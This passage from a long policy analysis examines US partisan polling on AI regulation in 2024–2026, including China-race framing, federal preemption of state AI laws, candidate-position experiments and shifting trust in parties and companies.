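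| Exporting powerful models to adversaries should be illegal (TIME, June 2024) | 59% | 73% | −14 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| Security requirements to keep foreign governments from getting AI technology (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 65% | 71% | −6 |
| Keeping AI from enemies, over freedom for developers (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 77% | 74% | +3 |
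| Shared safety standards with other countries (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 55% | 49% | +6 |
| Protecting the public, even if it slows innovation (Fox News, May 2026) | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| Maintaining safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025) | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| Coordinating AI regulation with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 |
| Developing AI with a broad group of allies (Gallup, 2025) | 58% | 30% | +28 |

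The questions at the two ends, which have the large gaps, are about America's position in the world. Those in the middle are about rules for American companies.

Export controls, which restrict what American firms may sell abroad, are the clearest case of a restriction that Republicans support more than Democrats do. The gap was 11 points in 2026, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could be small, but the 2024 question produced a similar one. Respondents in 2026 had also read that controls might hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries, and 72% of Republicans supported the controls despite this risk to competitiveness. Republicans seem quite willing to let a rule slow business down when it hurts China. Most Democrats also supported the controls, so the parties differ more in how much they support them than in whether they do.

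International coordination divides Democratic and Republican voters more sharply, but the gap depends heavily on the wording of the question. Fox offered only two choices, coordinating with other countries or acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose the first and about six in ten Republicans the second, a gap too large to be sampling error with some 400 respondents in each party. The AI Policy Institute's question instead proposed shared safety standards, compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and mentioned coordination with allies. It also listed objections, including that China would continue without restrictions. Republicans still supported the standards by 49% to 33%, and the 6-point gap between the parties was within the margin of error.

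When Gallup asked about developing AI with other countries, Republicans were much less keen than Democrats on a broad coalition, but only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone. Most of the Republican reluctance is about how many partners to have and how much say those partners should get.

Republicans even like the idea of a deal with China if Trump makes it. A week before the Fox poll, 77% of Republican voters in a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation said they would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, and only 9% were opposed. The wording strongly favored the agreement. Trump would "force them to agree to American rules", America, "not China", would set the global standard, and respondents read no argument against the deal. Either Trump's name or the promise of an American victory could therefore have produced the result. Still, it suggests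 that many Republicans who prefer to "act independently" object to foreign constraints on the United States, not to constraints on other countries.

Such a deal was at least possible this year. Seth and Quaggin report in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that Trump confirmed in July that AI would be on the agenda with China. The weak point of any agreement is trust. In the 2024 test, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Opponents of a treaty would certainly use this distrust, and a question that doesn't mention it probably overstates support. A proposal with inspections might do better, but none of these polls offered one.

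### Whether this argument divides voters more than others

In the AI polls covered so far, the widest party gaps are in questions about the race with China, mostly on how much the lead matters and whom to work with. Those gaps reach 20 to 28 points, compared with at most 12 on the main oversight questions in the June 2026 poll. The gap is 6 to 9 points on whether to keep or strengthen domestic rules even if that slows development.

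The partisan gap is probably wider when the question also says that safety rules would mean losing the race to China. Swartz describes a clear partisan difference in the April 2026 poll, and the Politico Poll found Trump's voters particularly attached to the US lead. These two results are the best evidence that the race argument can split voters over oversight itself, but they don't prove it, because the randomised experiment that would settle the question is still missing.

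The China argument differs from the others more clearly in its effect on overall support. Unlike security and consumer protection, the prospect of falling behind is a reason not to have rules. It lowered support for limits by 16 points in 2024, among a public whose parties had started out in agreement. It could therefore weaken support for oversight without polarizing it, by making voters in both parties a little less sure.

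That may be harder now that the argument is so closely associated with Trump. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI policy, while 42% of Republicans were not sure what they thought of it. Democrats who hear that America must beat China may now react mainly to Trump and hold their position more firmly.

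## The dispute over blocking state AI laws, and a test with candidates' party labels

President Trump and his allies cite the race with China to argue against strict federal rules for AI and against letting states write their own. The dispute over preemption, or blocking state AI laws, is the closest thing to a natural test of party cues on AI. From late 2025 Trump openly supported preemption, while many Republican governors and legislators continued to oppose it. If Republican voters take their opinions on AI from him, polls about state laws should show it.

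### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's spending and tax bill. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues write in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that states that passed such regulations would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against the moratorium because it would have overridden her state's existing laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

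Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after Blackburn abandoned it. Her objection was conditional, as she said that Congress could not block the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation". She later released a large AI bill whose full title includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". At least some of the 99 would probably have accepted a ban on state laws if a federal law had come with it.

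In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, as Trump wanted, and failed again. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and asked two White House officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband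 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Six months after the order, many states were increasingly regulating AI despite it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The case for one national rule

A large AI model is the same product in Ohio as in California, and training a separate version for each state would be extremely expensive. If states set different rules for testing, documenting or auditing models, a developer has to meet all of them at once or apply the strictest everywhere. The legislature of one big state can then set policy for the whole country, although most Americans can't vote for its members. Fifty sets of paperwork would also cost small companies proportionately more than large ones.

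There is also a safety argument for preemption. Federal experts are best placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and they have access to classified information that state officials lack. A single strong federal rule could protect the public better than a few state laws of uneven quality.

Some Democrats accept this reasoning. Representative Scott Peters of California praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" when he co-sponsored a House bill in July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office.

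This is a good argument for replacing state laws with a federal one, but not for the 2025 moratorium, which would have replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal research organisation. The argument is also stronger for rules on building models than for rules on using them. A company can change how a chatbot treats teenagers in Utah without retraining the model, and banks and insurers have long operated under rules that differ by state.

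Many opponents of preemption want Congress to set a minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. That would guarantee some protection everywhere, but developers could still face different additional rules in each of the fifty states. The choice between this and preemption depends on how strong the federal rule would be and how likely Congress is to update it as the technology changes.

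### Allies with different aims

Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, as well as attorneys general and legislators from both parties. They mostly wanted to keep powers that their states were already using. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's efforts to preempt state AI laws and pushed for an AI "bill of rights" there, though it failed. In Utah, the White House told Republicans that it categorically opposed an AI safety and transparency bill. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained that "an unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from dealing with their own problems.

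Some Republicans in Congress made a similar case on principle in interviews with the news site NOTUS after Trump signed his order. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana described the states as a petri dish for AI policy, and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket moratorium because he thought states were well placed to deal with privacy and safety. Neither asked for strict rules on AI developers.

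Family-policy groups had a narrower purpose. The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative think tank behind the anonymous-quotation test, wants companies to be liable when their chatbots harm children, and states have acted on this faster than Congress. Blackburn also raised the concerns of her state's musicians and other creators, who fear that AI will copy their voices and work. Consumer and privacy groups such as EPIC wanted to keep state protections against companies' misuse of data and AI.

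AI safety groups worried about catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported state laws on advanced AI because it expected states to pass them much faster than Congress could. Its money comes partly from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and takes the risk of AI disasters seriously. By late 2025 the group was a leading participant in a lobbying fight that Forbes put at $150 million.

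These groups could agree to block a bill more easily than to support one, which gives the other side a way to divide them. In June 2026 the White House offered to support a children's online safety law, a law against unauthorised digital copies of people, and federal age verification in return for preemption, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The first two almost exactly match Blackburn's concerns about children and creators. The offer contained little for people worried about catastrophic risk, and free speech groups objected to it.

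### The bargaining in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were already working on a different compromise. Their draft Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not have affected state laws of general application or rules on AI after its release. Laws on companion chatbots would therefore have survived, as the law firm DLA Piper explained in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but state laws on the developers of the most advanced models might not have. Family groups care about the chatbot laws, and safety groups care about the laws on developers.

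Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan wanted much more oversight, so both gave up a good deal. LawAI called the result a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". It advised preempting fewer state laws and giving the federal government stronger powers. Roll Call reported in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) that Democrats split between those willing to compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat undercut the draft.

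In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also replace state rules on those subjects with a national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

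Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by late September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for Senate Democratic leader for a plan that included independent evaluation of AI and perhaps a select committee. His letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) does not mention state laws.

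In the House, two Democrats and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas are starting a caucus on AI safety and innovation, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that state laws will continue to differ after the change of majority, but that a federal standard is now possible.

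### Did Republican voters follow the president?

In April 2025, before the moratorium became a national dispute, Eichen and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts ran a poll and found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. They concluded that the parties are "of one mind" because party had no significant effect once they took race, education, gender, income, ideology and age into account. That conclusion goes too far, because ideology and party overlap so much that accounting for ideology leaves party little to explain. A Republican who opposes regulation because she is conservative still contributes to the 12-point party gap. The poll does show that most Republicans wanted strict rules before the president took a side on state laws.

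Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025, during the fight over the defence bill. Two consecutive questions in its *National AI Toplines* show that Republicans view regulation of AI differently from regulation of business in general. On business, 61% of them worried that the government would regulate too much and 25% that it would regulate too little. On AI, 24% worried about too much regulation and 62% about too little. The gap between the parties in worry about too little regulation was 40 points for business and only 9 for AI. The survey opened with questions about trust in technology companies and their influence, which may have made AI regulation sound more appealing, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

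Asked who should write the rules, voters gave answers that depended heavily on the options.

| Poll | Federal option / state option | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Bar states from making AI laws / allow them | 30% / 57% | 41% / 47% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Single national standard / federal minimum that states can exceed | 24% / 61% | 46% / 38% |
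| Demand Progress, November 2025 | After a federal standard passes, prevent state rules / let states add to it | 22% / 64% | 40% / 44% |
| Politico, May 2026 | Federal government should set the rules / states should | 51% / 27% (Harris voters) | 59% / 24% (Trump voters) |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar states entirely / let them act, at least until Congress does | 16% / 73% | 20% / 67% |

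The last two rows can both be true, because a person can prefer federal rules and still want states to act while there are none. In May, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government in charge, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*. A month later, only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI.

The AI Policy Institute offered that middle position in its poll, and 47% of Republicans chose it. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. The institute combined these groups and emphasized that most voters want states to keep some authority. But combining the 47% with a different 20%, those who would bar state rules immediately, gives 67% of Republicans who apparently want Congress to have the last word eventually. Most of the opposition to preemption in the poll is to preemption without a federal law.

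The same distinction helps show whether Republicans followed Trump. Most Republicans clearly did not agree with the deregulators around him on whether AI needs rules. In the Politico poll, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and leave AI to the market, while about three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, said that Republican voters are "not buying this idea" that no regulation is best. On who should write the rules, many Trump voters share the president's preference for the federal government, at least if Congress writes some. Harris voters leaned the same way, by 51% to 27%, so this preference is not evidence of loyalty to Trump.

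A few voters may have moved with him. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement were split, 42% to 42%, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among other Trump voters, 54% put safety first even if China moved faster. This could be the effect of a party cue, since MAGA supporters presumably listen to Trump more. But people who join his movement may already have been more eager to beat China, and a single poll cannot separate the two explanations.

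A cue could also have influenced Trump voters because many of them appear to have had no firm opinion on state laws. NOTUS reported that more than 40% of Trump voters opposed blocking states from regulating AI in a poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov. Michael Toscano of the institute said its polls showed Trump voters opposed this "by a wide margin". If he is right, many of the rest must have been undecided.

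The dispute has two serious faults as a natural test of party cues, though. The pollsters did not ask Republicans the same question before and after Trump intervened, so nobody can measure how far his position moved them. Republicans also received conflicting cues. Voters in Florida could hear Trump call for preemption and DeSantis argue against it, and a loyal Republican could agree with either.

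### What happened when a pollster named the parties

Demand Progress came closer to testing party cues later in its survey, when it told Democrats that "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress" were the main sponsors of the bill to block state AI laws. Seventy percent of Democrats then thought their leaders should oppose the bill, and 15% thought they should support it. A few questions earlier, without Trump's name, Democrats had preferred letting states make AI laws by a smaller margin, 57% to 30%. The cue probably hardened their opposition, but the question had also changed from what the law should be to what party leaders should do. The survey did not give this version to Republicans, whose reaction would have been most informative.

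The pollster then described the fight over the defence bill to all respondents, attributing each argument to the party that made it. Democrats said that Republicans should not attach an unpopular provision to essential legislation. Republicans said that AI progress was essential for national security and that Democrats should not block innovation.

65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans sided with the Democratic argument, a party gap of 33 points. The gap in support for letting states act had been 10 points on the plain question about state laws. When asked next which party would be to blame for delaying the defence bill, 79% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans blamed the Republicans.

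This is how an issue on which voters mostly agree can start to look partisan. The last of these questions was hardly about AI any more. But the party labels came with a new dispute about military funding and an argument about national security, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 33 points the labels produced.

The number of respondents also fell, from 2,257 at the start to 1,842 for the parties' arguments and 1,468 for the final question, probably because people quit the survey. Those who continue with a long political survey may be more loyal to their party than those who quit, which would widen the gap. The same problems affect the two later Demand Progress rows in the table, because respondents reached those questions after reading about the party fight. Republicans went from slightly preferring to let states act to slightly preferring one national standard. They may like federal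 standards better than bare prohibitions, or they may have inferred which side their party was on and followed it.

### An experiment with candidates

Toscano and Stone used random assignment to test whether a candidate's position on AI matters to voters. The survey in which they tested the anonymous quotations also included this experiment:

1. Each respondent considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district in the 2026 election, chosen at random.
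2. The candidate had one of three positions, also chosen at random: support for laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children, support for laws limiting state AI regulation, or support for faster permits for power plants that serve AI data centres.
3. The respondent said whether this position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.
4. Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who were less likely from the share who were more likely. If 40% were more likely and 25% less likely, the candidate's score was +15.

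Each person judged only one of the six combinations, and about 1,000 people saw each.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Trump voters liked Republicans who supported it and Harris voters liked Democrats who did, both nationally and in the six states that Toscano and Stone sampled more heavily. Child protection is popular enough to keep voters' support when it comes with a party label. However, the position was presented without any downside or opponent, and about 80% of voters in the same survey wanted Congress to make companies liable for harm to children, so it would have been surprising if supporting it had hurt any candidate.

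Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about preemption, but in the states that Trump won most easily, voters aligned with either party reacted badly to Republican candidates who supported it. Republican candidates in other states did not face this reaction. Toscano and Stone write in their conclusion that Republican voters in blue states favoured candidates who backed preemption, which contradicts their earlier claim that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" are winners for elected officials.

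### How far the causal claim goes

Toscano and Stone write that their results are "genuine causal estimates" of how a candidate's position affects voters' views, though they add that people's reports of shifting their votes should be treated with some skepticism. Random assignment supports the causal claim, but the experiment measured how people said they would react. Many people answer "less likely to vote for" to express dislike of a policy, and then vote for their party anyway.

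The institute's web summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, drops the caution and says that these voters "will oppose Republican candidates at the ballot box" who push to accelerate AI. Toscano and Stone go nearly as far, concluding that a choice between pro-AI and anti-AI candidates would make Trump voters in red states switch. But each respondent saw only one candidate, so none faced that choice. A better test would be a conjoint experiment in which the candidates had party labels and positions on prices, immigration and AI.

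The effect on actual votes could be small even if every answer was sincere. Suppose a Republican who supports preemption would win a red district by 60% to 40%, and all of her voters are Trump voters. Suppose also that 40% of them say her position makes them less likely to vote for her. If one in ten of those people stayed home, she would lose 2.4 points and still win comfortably.

The red-state result also has a statistical weakness. Toscano and Stone noticed that Republicans in their six chosen states disliked preemption more than Republicans elsewhere did, and only then sorted all the states into red, purple and blue groups. Four of the six (Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) are in the red group, which means many of the respondents whose answers suggested the pattern also helped confirm it. The report calls Florida a red state, but its own rule puts Florida in the purple group,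 because Trump's 56% there in 2024 was not among his 17 highest shares.

Dividing about 6,200 people by candidate, position, type of state and the voter's own side makes 36 groups, with about 170 people in each if the groups were equal. If 35% of a group were more likely to support the candidate, 35% were less likely and 30% saw no difference, the margin of error would be about 13 points for that group's score and about 18 for a comparison between red and blue states. Weighting would widen both. Only a large penalty would stand out, and with so many groups, some apparent differences are bound to be due to chance.

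The sponsor's opposition to preemption matters here too, because a sponsor can still choose the candidates' positions when respondents are randomly assigned to see them. "Liable for harms to children" sounds much better than "limiting state AI regulation". A supporter of preemption would have described a single national safety standard, which 46% of Republicans preferred in the Demand Progress poll, and might have found no penalty.

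Demand Progress found something similar with a different sample, which makes the national result more trustworthy. It asked how voters would react if their member of Congress supported blocking all state AI laws. Among Republicans, 35% said they would be more likely to vote for the member and 40% said less likely, which is close to neutral, like the national Republican result in the experiment. Among Democrats, 28% said more likely and 47% said less likely.

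If preemption hurts Republicans at all in the reddest states, it is most likely to do so in primaries, as Toscano and Stone suggest. In a primary, a Trump voter who dislikes a candidate's position on AI can vote for another Republican, whereas in a general election the voter has to weigh that dislike against electing a Democrat. The experiment did not test this because it did not set one Republican against another.

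## Whether the gap between the parties is growing

Polls on state AI laws cannot show a trend, but a few pollsters have repeated broader questions about AI over several years. In those polls, the party gap has moved differently depending on whether the question measured worry about the technology, liking for the companies that build it, support for regulating it, or trust in one party to deal with it.

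The table collects repeated questions with figures for both parties. The figures on worry come from the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The two questions about confidence are from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, cities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The last row returns to the Maryland group's question about a required test.

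| Question | Years | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023, 2025 | 46%, 51% | 59%, 50% | −13, then +1 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024, 2026 | 59%, 65% | 60%, 53% | −1, then +12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024, 2026 | 54%, 74% | 70%, 61% | −16, then +13 |
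| Government should regulate AI (local officials) | 2022, 2023 | 75%, 84% | 43%, 68% | +32, then +16 |
| Government should require the test | 2024, 2025 | 88%, 81% | 76%, 84% | +12, then −3 |

Democrats became warier relative to Republicans by 13 to 29 points on measures of worry and confidence, while Republicans gained about 15 points on Democrats in support for rules. These shifts cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they show why a single answer about "polarization on AI" would be wrong.

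### Worry about the technology

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The gap had closed by 2025, as concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025 and concern among Republicans fell by 9 points after 2023. These opposite shifts are not visible in the figure for all adults, which was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025.

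Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which divides people by age instead of party, found that total concern was again 52% in June 2026. In one year, concern rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that in July, registered voters under 30 preferred Democratic candidates for Congress by 47% to 24%, while those aged 50 to 64 leaned Republican. Democrats have therefore probably become the more worried party on this question. But jobs may explain this change better than politics. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and young people would worry about that whichever party they preferred.

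Polls that asked other questions in 2026 also found Democrats more worried. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89% and 78%, so the parties differ more in how worried they are than in whether they worry. In late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a report for AP-NORC. Each of these gaps was measured only once, so they cannot show whether the gap between the parties is growing.

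Republicans' feelings about AI can also change quickly. In December 2025, 55% of them viewed it favourably and 38% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). In September 2026, when several AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, 47% viewed it favourably and 48% unfavourably. By the first days of October, just after Trump's summit with AI companies, the figures were 54% and 39%.

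The rebound could be a response to the president, but the evidence is weak. If Navigator interviewed about 400 Republicans each month, the 16-point change in net favourability would have a margin of error of at least 13 points. Most Americans (59%) had heard little or nothing about the summit's order renaming AI. Older men, a group that overlaps with Republicans, moved by 22 points in the same month. Comparing September with October would suggest that the parties are pulling apart, while comparing December with October would suggest that Republicans have not moved at all.

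### The companies

Republicans and Democrats have diverged more clearly over AI companies than over AI safety rules. In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies' reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios. The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that for a decade the public had associated big technology companies with the left.

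Pew's repeated question, which uses a different method, also supports the view that the gap is growing. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were equally doubtful that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, the share with doubts had risen 6 points among Democrats and fallen 7 points among Republicans, while the overall share stayed at 59%.

The change of president is the obvious explanation, since several technology executives moved closer to Trump after his election, but most voters know little about the people who run AI companies. In Navigator's October survey, 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. Elon Musk is well known, and his net favourability was +31 among Republicans and −20 among the whole public. Voters may be judging the industry by Musk, its most famous and most partisan figure.

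A majority of Republicans (53%) still lacked confidence in AI companies in 2026, and 67% told Quinnipiac that businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, compared with 84% of Democrats. Just 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, while 56% of Republicans said they did not know enough to answer.

### Support for regulation

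In polls from February and March 2026, the party gap on regulation varied with the question. The Vanderbilt Unity Poll figures are from Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), and the Annenberg figures are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. The Maryland row is from the group's February survey.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
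|---|---|---|---|
| Favour regulating AI (Vanderbilt) | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| Favour a government-designed test (Maryland) | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 88% | 59% | +29 |

Opinion cannot have moved by 34 points within a few weeks. Vanderbilt and the Maryland group asked whether people wanted rules, while Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked whether the government had done enough. Answers to the second question partly reflect views of the Trump administration. A Republican who wants AI regulated and trusts the president can sincerely say that the government is doing about the right amount.

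Annenberg's detailed tables support this interpretation. Few voters in either party thought the government had done too much (7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats), while 39% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount. The 24-point gap (margin of error about 7 points) is therefore almost entirely a difference between wanting more regulation and being content with what exists.

The polls also differ partly because they define party membership differently. Annenberg counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Quinnipiac counted them as independents. Quinnipiac's Democrats and Republicans are therefore more committed partisans, which tends to widen the gap between the parties.

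Among the repeated questions, the largest shift is in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. In February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence. Fox News had also found Republicans more confident than Democrats in June 2025, when 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats were confident that the government could regulate AI properly. In early 2026, Fox News reported that 63% of voters overall lacked confidence, little changed since 2023.

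Democrats seem to have lost trust in the people who would regulate AI rather than in regulation itself. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the EU. A federal testing office needs the confidence of both parties to last, and in the June 2026 poll Democrats' support was lowest for testing by the current federal government.

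Support for regulation has otherwise risen slightly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI in April 2025, and the share rose to 74% in March 2026. The share of likely voters who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 61% in March 2026 to 64% in September, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, but that change is small enough to be chance.

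An older survey shows that a party gap on AI can shrink. Hatz and colleagues asked 524 local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later whether the government should regulate AI. ChatGPT was released between the two waves. The share of officials who expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulation rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats. Democratic support had less room to rise, which accounts for part of the narrowing, but Republican support still went from a minority to a clear majority.

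Officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about what to do. Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy, including rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". Shared worry had therefore raised Republican support without removing the older disagreement about the role of government. The second wave came before Biden's executive order of October 2023, when neither party's leaders had taken a firm position. If a similar shock happened now, officials would already have heard their leaders argue about AI for three years.

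### Which party voters trust

Pollsters began to ask which party would handle AI better as the midterms approached. The Washington Times (2026) reported the NBC News poll, Fox News reported its own, and Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported the New York Times/Siena poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gives its September figures.

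| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 61% | −1 |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% | +5 |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | −2 |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 29% | +13 |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% | +2 |
| Navigator, October | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 |

The "everyone else" column varies in size mostly because the polls offered different answer options. Fox got almost everyone to choose a party. AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party (39%) or both equally. In the NBC poll, 33% thought both parties were inadequate and 24% saw little difference between them. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it.

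Among people who named a party, the Democratic share ranged from 49% to 59%. The two highest shares came from Quinnipiac and Navigator. Navigator, a progressive project, asked people to choose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans", which brings in an unpopular president. Rasmussen, whose polls usually favour Republicans more than others do, also described a significant Democratic advantage in September. A modest Democratic lead is therefore likely, but the 2-point lead in the AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a single poll could easily show either party ahead.

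The *Times* poll is the strangest result because AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. Rothschild reported that Republicans were 15 points ahead among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30. That 47-point gap is more than twice the 20-point gap between men (+14) and women (−6).

Voters' uncertainty is more striking than either party's lead. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults in July agreed with neither party on AI policy. Navigator found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of the people who identify with each party thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither.

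In Annenberg's survey, the gap between the parties was wider when a question named politicians. The survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight matters better than Trump. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so, a gap of 65 points. The same respondents were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little.

The Annenberg center emphasized that the gap on AI was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on the economy, immigration and inflation. But it was almost as large as the 66-point gap on lowering the cost of prescription drugs, an old issue on which both parties promise much the same thing. AI did stand out in another respect, because more respondents expected no difference between Harris and Trump on AI (24%) than on any other issue in the survey.

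### Four ways an issue becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues suggest how voters who are undecided between the parties might come to take sides, drawing on four state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022 and their survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They identify four choices, or triggers, that can bring old party loyalties into a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue ends up in.

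How lawmakers define a problem can affect whether a bill divides the parties. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could hide racial bias, and opponents denied that there was any. The Republican sponsor then emphasized that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept public access to the documents behind them, and passed the bill unanimously. Two years later in Colorado, a bill on insurers' use of AI centred on discrimination and passed on a party-line vote.

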